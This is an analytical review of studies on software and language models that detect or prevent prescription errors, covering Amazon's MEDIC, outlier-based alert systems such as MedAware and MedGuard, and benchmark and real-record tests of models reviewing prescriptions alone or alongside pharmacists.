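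MEDIC handles only electronic prescriptions, and the study covered only directions with a single dose and frequency. Such directions make up more than 98% of those at Amazon Pharmacy. The rest, such as one tablet in the morning and two at night, carry a higher risk of error, and staff have to write them without a suggestion.

### MEDIC against other language models

Reviewers examined suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and counted how many would have caused a near-miss if a technician had used them. They compared MEDIC with T5, a language model that Pais and colleagues fine-tuned on 1.5 million pairs of prescriber's text and approved direction, and with Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model that received up to ten worked examples with each request.

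T5 made 51% more of these errors than MEDIC (95% confidence interval 3% to 131%), and the best version of Claude made 338% more. Reviewers were needed because automatic text-similarity scores barely drop when "every 4 hours" is changed to "every 12 hours".

MEDIC's lead over T5 came from its guardrails, which withheld suggestions for roughly a fifth of the prescriptions (a figure heavily rounded under Amazon's confidentiality rules). On the rest, T5 made 42% fewer errors than MEDIC. T5 lost that advantage on the difficult prescriptions, where it still produced directions and gave misleadingly high confidence. The comparison also slightly favors MEDIC because a missing suggestion counts as no error, although the technician must then write the direction and may get it wrong. On these figures, T5 with MEDIC's guardrails might have done better than either system, but Pais and colleagues did not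 test that combination.

Claude also made 5.87 times as many clinically severe errors as MEDIC, according to pharmacists. In one case, Claude added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could kill a patient who also takes a long-acting insulin. But Claude received only the text of the direction, while MEDIC could look up the drug in its catalogue. In a small comparison of invented prescriptions, Claude and two other general-purpose models improved when the request included details of the drug. All three models date from 2023, so the 338% is a poor guide to current models. It is also weak evidence about general-purpose models that review a whole prescription, which is a different task.

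### The live test at Amazon Pharmacy

Pais and colleagues then replaced the pharmacy's existing software with MEDIC for a trial period. Near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the period before. The existing software already combined rules with machine learning, so the gain over technicians working without any software could be larger.

A near-miss in this study was a direction that a pharmacist sent back to the technician. The number of near-misses depends on how many errors technicians make and how many of those errors pharmacists catch. Suppose that technicians make 1,000 errors and pharmacists catch 900. If MEDIC cuts the errors to 670 and pharmacists still catch 90%, near-misses fall by 33% to 603, and the errors that get through fall from 100 to 67. But if technicians still made 1,000 errors and pharmacists caught only 603 because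 they became less careful with neatly worded directions, near-misses would fall by the same amount, while the errors that get through would rise to 397.

The favourable explanation is more likely, because MEDIC's suggestions did well in the earlier review. Technicians also adopted suggestions 28.5% more often and made 44.3% fewer edits to the ones they adopted, though fewer edits could reflect better suggestions or less scrutiny. Data on errors that reached patients would help show which explanation is right, but the study does not report them.

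The study had no control group, so other changes at the pharmacy during the trial could have contributed to the 33% fall in near-misses. Amazon also had an interest in the outcome. The authors' affiliations include Amazon, Stanford and the University of Washington, and Amazon's own committees approved the research. Pais and colleagues published ratios instead of error rates for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders cannot work out how many near-misses the 33% represents.

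### How software scores an unusual order

MEDIC copies the prescriber's mistakes. Other systems try to find those mistakes by learning what normal prescribing looks like and flagging the outliers. *Better medicine through machine learning* explains that the software estimates how probable an order is for a patient like the one it was written for, and flags it if the probability is very small.

Suppose a hospital's records contain 20,000 methotrexate orders for patients with arthritis, of which 10 are for daily doses and the rest for weekly doses. The estimated probability of a daily order is 10 in 20,000, or 0.0005. The software can score how unusual an order is by taking the negative base-10 logarithm of its probability, which is about 3.3 for a daily order and almost zero for a weekly one. It flags the daily order if the hospital sets the threshold at 3 (a probability of 1 in 1,000), but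 not if the threshold is 4 (1 in 10,000).

The score depends on which facts about the patient the software uses. *DDC-Outlier*, an early Brazilian system, used only dose and daily frequency. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* criticises it for leaving out age and weight, because an ordinary adult dose can be a serious overdose for a small child.

MedGuard, a Taiwanese system, scores pairs of drugs and diagnoses instead. Its basis is a measure called lift, which *A Probabilistic Model for Reducing Medication Errors* labels Q:

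Q = P(drug and diagnosis) ÷ (P(drug) × P(diagnosis))

For example, suppose a drug appears on 10,000 of a million prescriptions and a diagnosis on 20,000. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together on about 200. If they actually appear together on 6,000, Q is 30, and the drug is probably a treatment for that condition. If they appear together on 20, Q is 0.1, and the pair is unusual.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of MedGuard, whose developers derived a list of accepted drug-diagnosis and drug-drug pairs from 1.3 billion Taiwanese prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug, MedGuard looks for a diagnosis or another drug on the prescription that would justify it, and raises an alert if it finds none. It would flag azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, for a patient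 whose only diagnoses were diabetes, insomnia and a severe soft-tissue infection.

The choice of threshold affects both how many errors a system catches and how many false alarms staff must deal with. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model that predicts corrections to prednisolone doses. The model caught 95% of the orders that needed correction, but only 1.3% of its flags were right, so a pharmacist would have to look at about 77 flags to find one real problem.

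### Trials of MedAware, Lumio and MedGuard

MedAware, from an Israeli company, learns which patients normally receive each drug and flags orders that do not fit (Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues, 2020, *Associations of physicians’ prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*). Lumio, from a Paris company, combines a learned model with fixed rules. MedAware and MedGuard alert the doctor, while Lumio alerts a pharmacist.

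| System and site | Sample | Alert rate | Alerts judged valid | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAware, Sheba Medical Center, Israel | 78,017 orders | 0.4% | 85% | 43% or 48% |
| MedAware, second Israeli hospital | About 25,000 orders | 1.6% | 72% | 41% |
| MedAware, Boston | 10,668 alerts, 300 of them reviewed | – | 80% | Past records only |
| Lumio, France | 3,364 orders | – | 74% | Past records only |
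| MedGuard, Taichung, Taiwan | 438,558 prescriptions | 2.3% | Not assessed | 57% |

The Sheba trial ran for 16 months on one medical ward. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports changed or cancelled orders for 135 of 282 alerts (48%), while Liu and colleagues give 43%. Both figures are high for prescribing alerts, since a systematic review that Liu and colleagues cite found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Sixty per cent of the Sheba alerts came after the ward had the medicine, for instance because the patient's vital signs had changed. A pharmacist who checks an order once, before dispensing, cannot catch these problems.

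*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that Sheba's older rule-based system produced almost 100 times as many alerts as MedAware, and that MedAware prompted more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The second comparison is presumably per alert, in which case the older system still prompted about twelve times as many changes in total. A hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware would interrupt its doctors far less but could lose most of the changes the rules prompted. Sheba ran MedAware on top of its rules, according to *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*.

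The second Israeli hospital had 600 beds and no earlier decision support. MedAware's models came from another medical centre. On three years of the hospital's past orders, 69% of the alerts that clinicians reviewed were relevant. After the developers adjusted the models to local practice, the share in live use was 72%. Some false alerts occurred because the software had matched a drug to the wrong entry in the hospital's catalogue, or because part of the patient's record had failed to transfer. One of the investigators had received fees from MedAware.

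The Boston results come from *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), a study of past records at two academic medical centres. The existing rule-based software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. MedCity News reports that the company had no part in the study's design or funding. An earlier Boston study by Gordon Schiff and others was less favourable. Three quarters of the alerts were valid, and about 56% were both valid and clinically useful.

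MedGuard's 57% is a different measure because Liu and colleagues count two responses as acceptance and do not separate them. A doctor can change the flagged prescription, or click to add to the record a diagnosis that MedGuard suggests to justify the drug. Many of the accepted alerts concerned good prescriptions whose records lacked a diagnosis to justify them. For amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, doctors accepted 92 suggestions, and every one added a diagnosis of high blood pressure.

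In a two-year study of an earlier MedGuard version, doctors accepted 48.88% of alerts, but only 28.08% of those acceptances led to a changed prescription. About 14% of all alerts therefore changed a prescription, well below MedAware's share at either Israeli hospital.

Suggested diagnoses also create a risk that the Taichung study did not examine. If a doctor picks the wrong drug from a menu and then clicks on the suggested diagnosis that fits it, the alert disappears and the recorded diagnosis matches the wrong drug. A pharmacist who later compares the two would find nothing wrong.

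Acceptance fell from 72% at the start of the year to 51% at the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors had learned to avoid obvious mismatches, which left the more debatable cases. Alert fatigue or the departments that joined partway through the year could also explain the fall. The study had no comparison group and did not measure harm to patients. At least one author was affiliated with AESOP Technology, which developed MedGuard.

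### Common mistakes look normal

An outlier system judges whether an order is correct by how common it is, so the more often prescribers make a mistake, the less likely the software is to flag it. In the methotrexate example, 10 of 20,000 past orders were written as "daily", and the software flagged the next one. If there had been 200 such orders, the probability would be 0.01 and the score only 2, so the software would not flag the next one.

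A mistake can also look normal because it resembles a different correct order. A doctor who clicks on metoprolol tartrate instead of succinate has chosen a common drug for a patient with high blood pressure, possibly at an ordinary dose. *Data Cleaning*, a guide to errors in research data, calls such cases "erroneous inliers" and says they often escape detection.

The trials of MedAware cannot show how many errors the software misses, because reviewers looked only at the alerts. At Sheba, about 240 alerts were valid, and the software left more than 77,700 orders unflagged. If 1% of those contained an error, MedAware would have missed about 777 errors and caught fewer than a quarter of the total. The 1% is hypothetical, but a hospital could estimate the real rate by asking pharmacists to review a random sample of unflagged orders. Hêche and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that outlier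 systems often had a positive predictive value above 75%, but that researchers had not systematically measured sensitivity.

The early version of MedGuard's model is an exception. Measured against expert judgement, it had a sensitivity of 75.9% and a specificity of 89.5%. *A Probabilistic Model for Reducing Medication Errors* also gives an accuracy of 45% for inappropriate prescriptions, which is probably the positive predictive value. The three figures are consistent if about one in ten of the test prescriptions was inappropriate. In ordinary practice, where errors are rarer, a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

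### Correct treatments can look wrong

The Taichung trial shows the opposite failure. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, to protect patients who take steroids. MedGuard found no matching diagnosis and suggested reflux disease or an ulcer, which the patients did not have. The rheumatologists accepted none of its suggestions. Surgeons also accepted none. They use colchicine for inflammation after an operation, but MedGuard suggested gout. Psychiatrists accepted about a quarter of the suggestions. They prescribe quetiapine in low doses for insomnia or anxiety and in high doses for schizophrenia, but the software mostly linked it with the conditions treated with high doses.

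In ophthalmology, where diagnoses and prescriptions are more straightforward, doctors accepted 97% of the alerts. A hospital-wide average therefore hides specialties where nearly every alert is useless, and doctors there may learn to dismiss the occasional useful ones.

More data could fix some of these false alarms. Omeprazole with steroids is routine in rheumatology, so a model that gave more weight to the specialty and the patient's other drugs should learn to accept it. Treatments for rare diseases are harder, because even a national database may contain only a few examples. The software cannot use frequency to tell such an order from a mistake, so the pharmacist has to look up the treatment or call the prescriber.

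### Adding rules and pharmacists' past decisions

Fixed rules can cover part of what an outlier system misses. A rule against daily methotrexate for arthritis applies however often prescribers make that mistake. Lumio's developers combined rules with machine learning partly for this reason. They say in Healthcare IT News' *Machine learning-based CDS can accurately intercept Rx errors, study finds* that the combination reduces alert fatigue and avoids "overfitting errors", meaning that the system is less likely to learn the mistakes in its training data.

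In 2020, Jennifer Corny and others tested Lumio on the orders of 412 patients. A pharmacist had also analysed these prescriptions, so the researchers could measure missed errors as well as false alarms. According to *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Lumio caught 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention, and 74% of its flags were correct. A pharmacist who reviewed only the flagged orders would have missed about a quarter of those that needed intervention.

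*Artificial intelligence in the field of pharmacy practice* reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 for Lumio and 0.65 for the existing decision support on the same patients. This measure is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen problem order above a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, have since developed a Korean system on the same principle to support prescription review.

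The learned part of such a system can train on orders that people corrected in the past, so it does not have to assume that unusual orders are wrong. But if pharmacists routinely overlooked an interaction, the training data label orders with that interaction as correct. The corrections can also be misleading. Researchers in Chicago and St Louis trained a model on orders that doctors had cancelled, and estimated that only about 70% of the cancellations were real medication errors.

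A large data set does not solve this problem. Hêche and colleagues describe a model from Strasbourg that learned from pharmacists' interventions in a set of more than two million records. It identified 46% of the cases in which a pharmacist had intervened.

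## Language models reviewing prescriptions on their own

A pharmacist can also ask a general-purpose language model to review a prescription. The model draws on drug labels and guidelines instead of past orders, so it could in principle flag a mistake that an outlier system would miss because the mistake is common in the hospital's records. It could also in principle let a rare but correct treatment through without flagging it.

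In a December 2025 study, the best language models scored higher than pharmacists on textbook cases. But in another study from the same month, a model reviewing the records of real NHS patients flagged everyone who had a problem but gave a fully correct review for fewer than half of the patients.

### What the model receives and returns

The request usually contains the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and allergies, followed by each drug with its strength and directions. The model's instructions are to act as a clinical pharmacist, list every problem with a reason, and state clearly if there are none. For example, a man with an active stomach ulcer might be prescribed ibuprofen for back pain. A good answer would point out that ibuprofen can make the ulcer bleed and suggest paracetamol instead.

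Researchers mark written answers either by comparing them with an answer key or by asking a clinician to judge each one. Using a key is fast and repeatable but gives no credit for a real problem that the key leaves out. A clinician can recognise an unexpected but valid finding, but a well-written explanation may sway their judgement.

### A test made from textbooks

*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduces RxBench, a test made from eight textbooks for training clinical pharmacists in China. It has 1,150 questions with one right option, 230 with several, and 879 prescriptions that need a written review. The questions cover 14 types of error, including wrong doses, interactions, the wrong liquid for diluting an injection and a missing record of an allergy test.

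For the written reviews, each model received definitions of the 14 types. It had to name the type of error and suggest a correction. Software then calculated a score:

Score = 0.4 × mark for the error type + 0.6 × mark for the suggestion

The mark for the error type is an F1 score, as in the tests of MEDIC. The mark for the suggestion depends on how many points from the answer key it covers and how closely its wording resembles the key. If a prescription contains two types of error and the model names only one, its F1 is 0.67. If its suggestion earns 0.5, the total is 0.57.

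A model that names the wrong type of problem scores zero, however good its suggestion. This is harsh because the types overlap. For example, if a dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, the answer key might list "inappropriate dosing regimen", and a reviewer who proposed the correct lower dose but chose "unsuitable patient population" would score zero. The written scores therefore probably understate how many problems people and models noticed.

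Twenty-seven pharmacists from three hospitals took a 100-question version of the test. The table compares the most junior and most senior of the three ranks with the best general-purpose model on each kind of question.

| | One right option (51 questions) | Several right options (10 questions) | Written review (39 prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Principal pharmacists | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
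| Best general-purpose model | 0.94 (Grok 4) | 0.80 (Qwen3-235B) | 0.43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

These three models came out between April and July 2025. Most of the 18 models in the study came out between late 2024 and mid-2025.

Grok 4 did slightly better than the principal pharmacists on questions with one right option, answering 48 of 51 correctly to their average of 46. Yang and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but a gap of two questions out of 51 could not be significant on its own, so they presumably pooled individual pharmacists' answers. On all 1,150 questions of this kind, Grok 4 scored 0.86 and the best model, DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025), scored 0.88.

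The very large gap on questions with several right options is based on only ten questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. The pharmacists scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on F1, which gives partial credit. They usually found most of the right options but missed one or added a wrong one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly ahead on the written reviews, which are closest to a pharmacist's real work. But the choice of model matters a great deal, as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.23, slightly below the most junior pharmacists. Progress has also been fast. In a 2024 comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, ChatGPT scored 5.23 on prescription review and pharmacists scored 9.90.

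The pharmacists had two hours to answer 100 questions without reference books. At work they would look up an unfamiliar drug, but it is unclear how much this would have helped. Alsaudi, Shilbayeh and Abu-Farha (2025), in *Benchmarking ChatGPT-3.5 and OpenAI o3 Against Clinical Pharmacists*, gave 25 clinical pharmacists in Jordan two days and free use of references to answer 60 multiple-choice questions. These pharmacists averaged 69.7%, while OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, scored 83.3%. When o3 answered the same questions again two weeks later, 11 right answers had become wrong and only three wrong ones had become right, which lowered its score to 70.0%. A single run can therefore overstate a model's accuracy.

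A textbook case is also easier than a real one because its writer has deliberately put an error in the prescription and supplied the facts needed to find it. In practice, the pharmacist may have to find one relevant blood test among hundreds of old entries, or realise that the record is incomplete.

### The NHS test with real records

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave the records of real patients from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England to gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download this model, so the researchers could run it inside the secure system that held the data.

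The model received each patient's coded history in date order, including medicines, diagnoses, test results and hospital visits. The 2.1 million adults in the data set had an average of about 1,000 recorded events each from general practice alone. The records did not include doctors' free-text notes, and the model could not consult a drug reference. It had to list the problems and the evidence for them, decide whether any needed action, and propose a specific plan.

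The researchers chose patients to vary in complexity. The first 100 met a prescribing safety indicator, a rule that identifies a known hazard such as methotrexate prescribed without folic acid. Another 100 met no indicator but were otherwise similar. The last 100 came from the remaining patients, half of whom the model had flagged. The team then excluded 23 patients, mostly for poor data, leaving 277.

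An experienced clinician then examined each record together with the model's answer and found that 206 patients had a problem that needed action. For these patients, the clinician marked the model's reviews on three levels of success, and a review had to pass one level to reach the next.

| Level | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| It lists every problem and no false ones | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
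| It proposes the right action | 71 of 121 | 58.7% |

At the second level, 85 reviews failed. In 57 of them, the model listed both real and false problems. In the other 28, it listed only real problems but missed at least one. At the third level, 46 proposals were partly right and four were wrong.

Of the 71 patients without a problem, the model correctly left 59 unflagged, a specificity of 83.1%. Of the 206 patients with a problem, 71 (34%) received a fully correct review. Together, that makes 130 fully correct reviews out of 277 (46.9%), but in 59 of them the right answer was that nothing needed to change.

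The flag is enough for a pharmacist deciding whose record to open first. But a pharmacist who wants to act on the model's plan needs all three levels to be right, and for patients with a problem, all three were right only about a third of the time.

### Correct facts, wrong advice

Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures and sorted them by cause. Of these, 25 (14%) were factual errors. In the other 153 (86%), the model generally had the relevant pharmacological knowledge but applied it badly to the patient or the health service.

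| Cause | Failures | Example of the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence with too little information | 51 | Withhold methotrexate, without consulting the specialist |
| A guideline that does not suit the patient | 49 | Restart four heart medicines in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets that make up one dose |
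| False facts | 25 | Treat an angina medicine as if it contained clopidogrel |
| A sensible goal by an unsafe route | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

The ramipril patient was a 56-year-old woman with prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of this blood pressure drug. The model called the second prescription a duplicate and advised stopping it, but the doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. A pharmacist who followed the advice would have cut her dose by a third. The researchers had told the model in its instructions that doctors often combine prescriptions in this way. In a similar case, the model recommended replacing two perindopril tablets with one 6 mg tablet, a strength that does not exist.

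A frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure, coronary heart disease and kidney disease had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The language model treated all four as omissions and recommended restarting them. Restarting them might suit a younger, stronger patient, but the clinician judged that stopping them was appropriate care near the end of life.

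Another patient, a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, had no insulin in her record, so the model recommended starting it urgently. People with this condition cannot survive long without insulin, so she must already have been getting it, probably through a hospital clinic whose prescriptions did not appear in the GP's data. The clinician saw the same record and recognised that it was incomplete.

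Looking up official drug information could prevent some of the factual errors. Across three patients, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, once as a product containing clopidogrel, once as a calcium channel blocker and once as an opioid. The correct entry in a drug database would have identified the drug. But a database entry for ramipril would not show that this patient's two ramipril tablets made up one intended dose.

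### How much harm the advice could do

A clinician also graded the harm that could result from following each piece of faulty advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5%, and moderate harm, such as a need for further treatment, in 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause death. However, the medicines were mostly long-term ones, and Normand and colleagues point out that errors in emergency prescribing could be more dangerous.

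The severe case concerned a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. She was taking verapamil, which can worsen heart failure, and the model recommended stopping it immediately. Flagging the drug was justified, but she was probably taking it to control her heart rate. The clinician wanted someone to find out why she was taking it and discuss a safer alternative with a specialist before stopping it.

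The researchers' instructions may have encouraged this answer. They asked for specific actions that resolve the problem directly, and ruled out extra monitoring when the medicine itself was causing the problem. Their example of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", although it concerned a different risk. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that asking for decisive action may have made the model overconfident. They counted 54 of the 178 failures in which the model should have gathered more information before recommending a change. A prompt that allowed it to ask a question first might have prevented some of these.

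### Reasons to doubt the 100% sensitivity

The clinician marked each case while the model's answer was on the screen. This can cause anchoring, a tendency to judge in line with an answer one has already seen. To record a problem the model had missed, the clinician had to notice it in a long record after reading a confidently worded list that left it out. The true sensitivity could therefore be lower than reported. Anchoring could also have led the clinician to accept some false alarms, which would inflate the specificity and the 46.9%. A second clinician working without the model's answers would have provided a check, but only one clinician took part, partly because few people had access to the data.

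Repeated runs provide some evidence of anchoring. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. Patients it had flagged at first were flagged again 96.4% of the time, so on a typical rerun it would miss about seven of the 206 with a problem. Patients it had not flagged at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. From these rates, they calculated that a rerun would agree with the clinician for about 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the original run, which the clinician had seen. They regard the 7.9-percentage-point difference as the minimum effect of anchoring.

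The content of the reviews varied even more than the flags. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst of a patient's ten runs differed by 0.55 on average. Only 14% of patients got highly consistent reviews. A pharmacist who runs the model once can't see this variation. Comparing several runs, as the Michigan image model does, could reveal some of the uncertainty, but not a mistake that every run shares.

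Problems were also far more common in the sample, where 74% of patients had one, than they would be in most pharmacies. If only one patient in 20 had a problem, about three in four flags would be false.

The researchers made a separate estimate for the general adult population from 95 patients who met no safety indicator. The clinician agreed with 46 of the model's 51 flags in this group and found no problems in the 44 patients it had not flagged. The number of flags was therefore a bigger concern than false alarms. At the estimated rate of 46%, the model would flag about 980,000 of the region's 2.1 million adults, while the eight safety indicators that the team validated would together flag about 3,000 at any one time. A health service could not send 980,000 patients to a pharmacist, so it would also need the model to rank problems by urgency.

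The reviews were also worse for patients with complicated treatment. Based on the clinician's marks, the average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, who have the most to gain from a careful review. Average scores were almost identical when the researchers added a line describing the same patient as White, Asian or Black.

### Specialised training or a stronger general model

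A hospital could try to improve on these results by training a model specifically for prescription review. Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from April 2025 that had performed moderately well on their test. They trained it on about 2,500 written reviews with a method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights alone and adds a small correction to each layer:

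New weights = W + 2BA

W is the layer's original table of weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables that the training adjusts. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, W contains 25 million numbers, while B and A together contain only 320,000. Training therefore takes far fewer computing resources than adjusting the whole model.

After training, the model scored nearly 30% higher on written reviews. It ranked first overall, ahead of much larger models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at naming the type of error.

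The training and test questions both came from textbooks, which makes the result less impressive. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates and close copies, but the model could still learn how textbooks phrase a correction and which label they choose when several would fit, and both would raise its score. Measuring how much of the gain came from learning these patterns would require testing the model on prescriptions from a hospital that supplied none of the training cases.

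The NHS study also included MedGemma, which Google made by giving its Gemma 3 model extra medical training. Software scored each model's answers from 0 to 1. All four models in the table date from 2025.

| Model | Extra medical training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 0.334 |
| MedGemma 27B | Yes | 0.239 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.196 |

Medical training raised Gemma's score by 22%, but both general-purpose gpt-oss models still scored higher. Normand and colleagues conclude that general reasoning ability and size within a model family matter more than medical training. They overstate the effect of size, reporting a 37.4% decrease from the larger gpt-oss model to the smaller one when the fall from 0.459 to 0.334 is 27%. They probably divided the difference by the smaller model's score, which gives 37.4%, instead of the larger model's.

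More importantly, the marking favoured gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the answer key by summarising the clinician's comments on its own reviews. If MedGemma had found a real problem that gpt-oss-120b and the clinician both missed, it would have lost marks. The gap between the two families may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. The comparison between Gemma and MedGemma is fairer because neither contributed to the key.

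Having the model reason for longer did not clearly help either. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435, slightly below its score at medium effort, and raised more false alarms. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because in both, extra training improved the model that received it. Qwen's training covered the exact task on which Yang and colleagues tested it, while MedGemma's covered medicine more broadly. Neither model was trained on a pharmacist's reviews of real NHS records, which would be the most promising way to teach a model about split doses and hospital-supplied insulin. Until someone tests such training, a strong general-purpose model is probably the better starting point, since it needs no extra training data and a hospital can replace it when a better one appears.

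### Results from 2026

Newer tests confirm that a model can notice that something is wrong with a prescription and still miss many of the problems. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five chatbots in April 2026 on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists, which contained 270 known problems. A chatbot got credit only if it named the problem and gave the right reason.

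| Chatbot and version | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Kimi (K2) | 70% |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 65% |
| Qwen (3.5-Plus) | 57% |
| Doubao (Seed 2.0 Pro) | 52% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 45% |

The ChatGPT result is weak evidence about OpenAI's current models, because the model tested, GPT-4o mini, is a small one from 2024. The test also used Chinese prescribing rules, which probably helped the Chinese models.

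Even Kimi missed 80 of the 270 problems. This is consistent with the 100% sensitivity in the NHS study, which counts patients instead of problems. If a model finds one of a patient's three problems, it has correctly flagged the patient but missed the other two problems. A pharmacist who corrects only the listed problem would still dispense a faulty prescription.

The chatbots were best at spotting the wrong dosage form or route, finding 78% of these problems on average. They found only 41% of the drugs that did not match the diagnosis. They did better on respiratory prescriptions (74%) than on cancer prescriptions (47%), which often involve complicated combinations of drugs. Huang and colleagues did not count false alarms in these results, so a chatbot that listed every conceivable problem would have scored well. The researchers suggest that commercial prescription-review software performs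 better, at over 95%, but they did not run any on the same prescriptions.

Results for antibiotics look better. Drug Topics' *Large Language Models Support Antimicrobial Stewardship Pharmacy Services* (2026) reports a study in which DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen averaged 86 out of 100 on an exam about national guidelines and 92.3 on 20 real prescriptions with errors. The models were particularly good at detecting an antibiotic without a matching diagnosis, the kind of mismatch the chatbots in the competition test often missed. But all 20 prescriptions were faulty, so the study could not measure how often the models would flag a correct one. The models also had difficulty with individual hospitals' rules, much as gpt-oss-120b had with NHS practice.

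In Shanghai, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model with access to package inserts on both faulty and sound prescriptions. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, they report that the model flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions and did not flag 136 of the 151 sound ones.

Models also do very well at finding errors that researchers have planted in a document. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports a study of simulated hospital discharge summaries for cancer patients. Two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, found 97.8% and 87.8% of the planted errors, while cancer specialists averaged 47.8%. These were documentation errors, and many probably contradicted something else in the summary. Reading every line carefully gives a model an advantage with such errors, but not when the decisive fact is missing from the text,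 as with the diabetic patient's insulin.

Researchers have also begun to study stand-alone review in specialised hospital care. *Real-world evaluation of large language models in detecting drug-related problems* (2026) compares models with clinical pharmacists in the care of patients with blood disorders. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tests the model against a commercial interaction checker for intensive care patients. Such comparisons measure agreement, which can differ from accuracy. For example, a model that correctly dismisses a trivial interaction listed by the checker appears to have missed one.

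*RxEval* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest in any of these studies. It asked them to recommend medicines for a patient rather than review a finished prescription. Even these two models sometimes ignored a documented allergy or a medicine the patient was already taking. In other cases, they did not infer from the laboratory results that the patient's kidneys were failing, and so did not adjust the prescription. These individual examples do not show how often such mistakes happen, but the same mistakes would cause a model reviewing prescriptions to approve a dangerous one.

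Tests on real patient records will probably keep lagging behind the newest models. Normand and colleagues had to work inside the secure system that held the NHS data, and that system lacked the computing power to run the largest models available. They also lost access to the data less than a month after settling on their final set-up, so they could not correct the prompt and try again.

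## Pharmacists and language models reviewing prescriptions together

In most pharmacies, a language model would review prescriptions with a pharmacist, who would read its findings and decide what to do about them. Two studies have measured how well this works. In Singapore, pharmacists found 46% of the errors in complex hospital cases on their own and 61% with a model's help, a difference that could be due to chance. In Shanghai, pharmacists found 55% of the faulty outpatient prescriptions on their own and 98% with a model.

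Both studies used a crossover design, in which every pharmacist works both with and without the model. Some start with it and others without it. This prevents the model from looking useful merely because the better pharmacists had it.

### Complex hospital cases in Singapore

For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues wrote 40 fictional patient cases containing 91 prescribing errors adapted from a hospital's reports. The typical patient had 13 medication orders, and 16 of the 40 patients had moderate to severe kidney disease, which changes the correct dose of many drugs. A panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors wrote the answer key and judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

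Six hospital pharmacists took part, four with two to five years of experience and two with more than ten. Each had an hour and a half to review seven or eight cases, then waited at least a day and reviewed a different set. In one of the two rounds, the cases came with a review by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that had done better than four others in a preliminary test. The pharmacists could consult the hospital's protocols in both rounds. An answer counted as correct only if it named the drug, identified the problem and proposed an acceptable action that posed no significant risk to the patient.

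| | Errors found | Findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 52% |
| Model alone | 51% | 35% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 57% |

Ong and colleagues call the first measure accuracy, but they calculate sensitivity, the share of errors identified by the panel that a reviewer also found. About two in three of the model's own findings were wrong. The pharmacists seem to have rejected many of the wrong ones, since their findings were slightly more reliable with the model than without it.

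However, the differences between the three modes were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the study does not establish a real improvement, though one is plausible. If all three modes were equally good, differences at least this large would still appear in 38% of such experiments. Scores had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and with that much variation, six pharmacists are too few to distinguish a 15-point gain from chance. The pharmacists also saw different cases in each round, so some may have had easier cases when working with the model.

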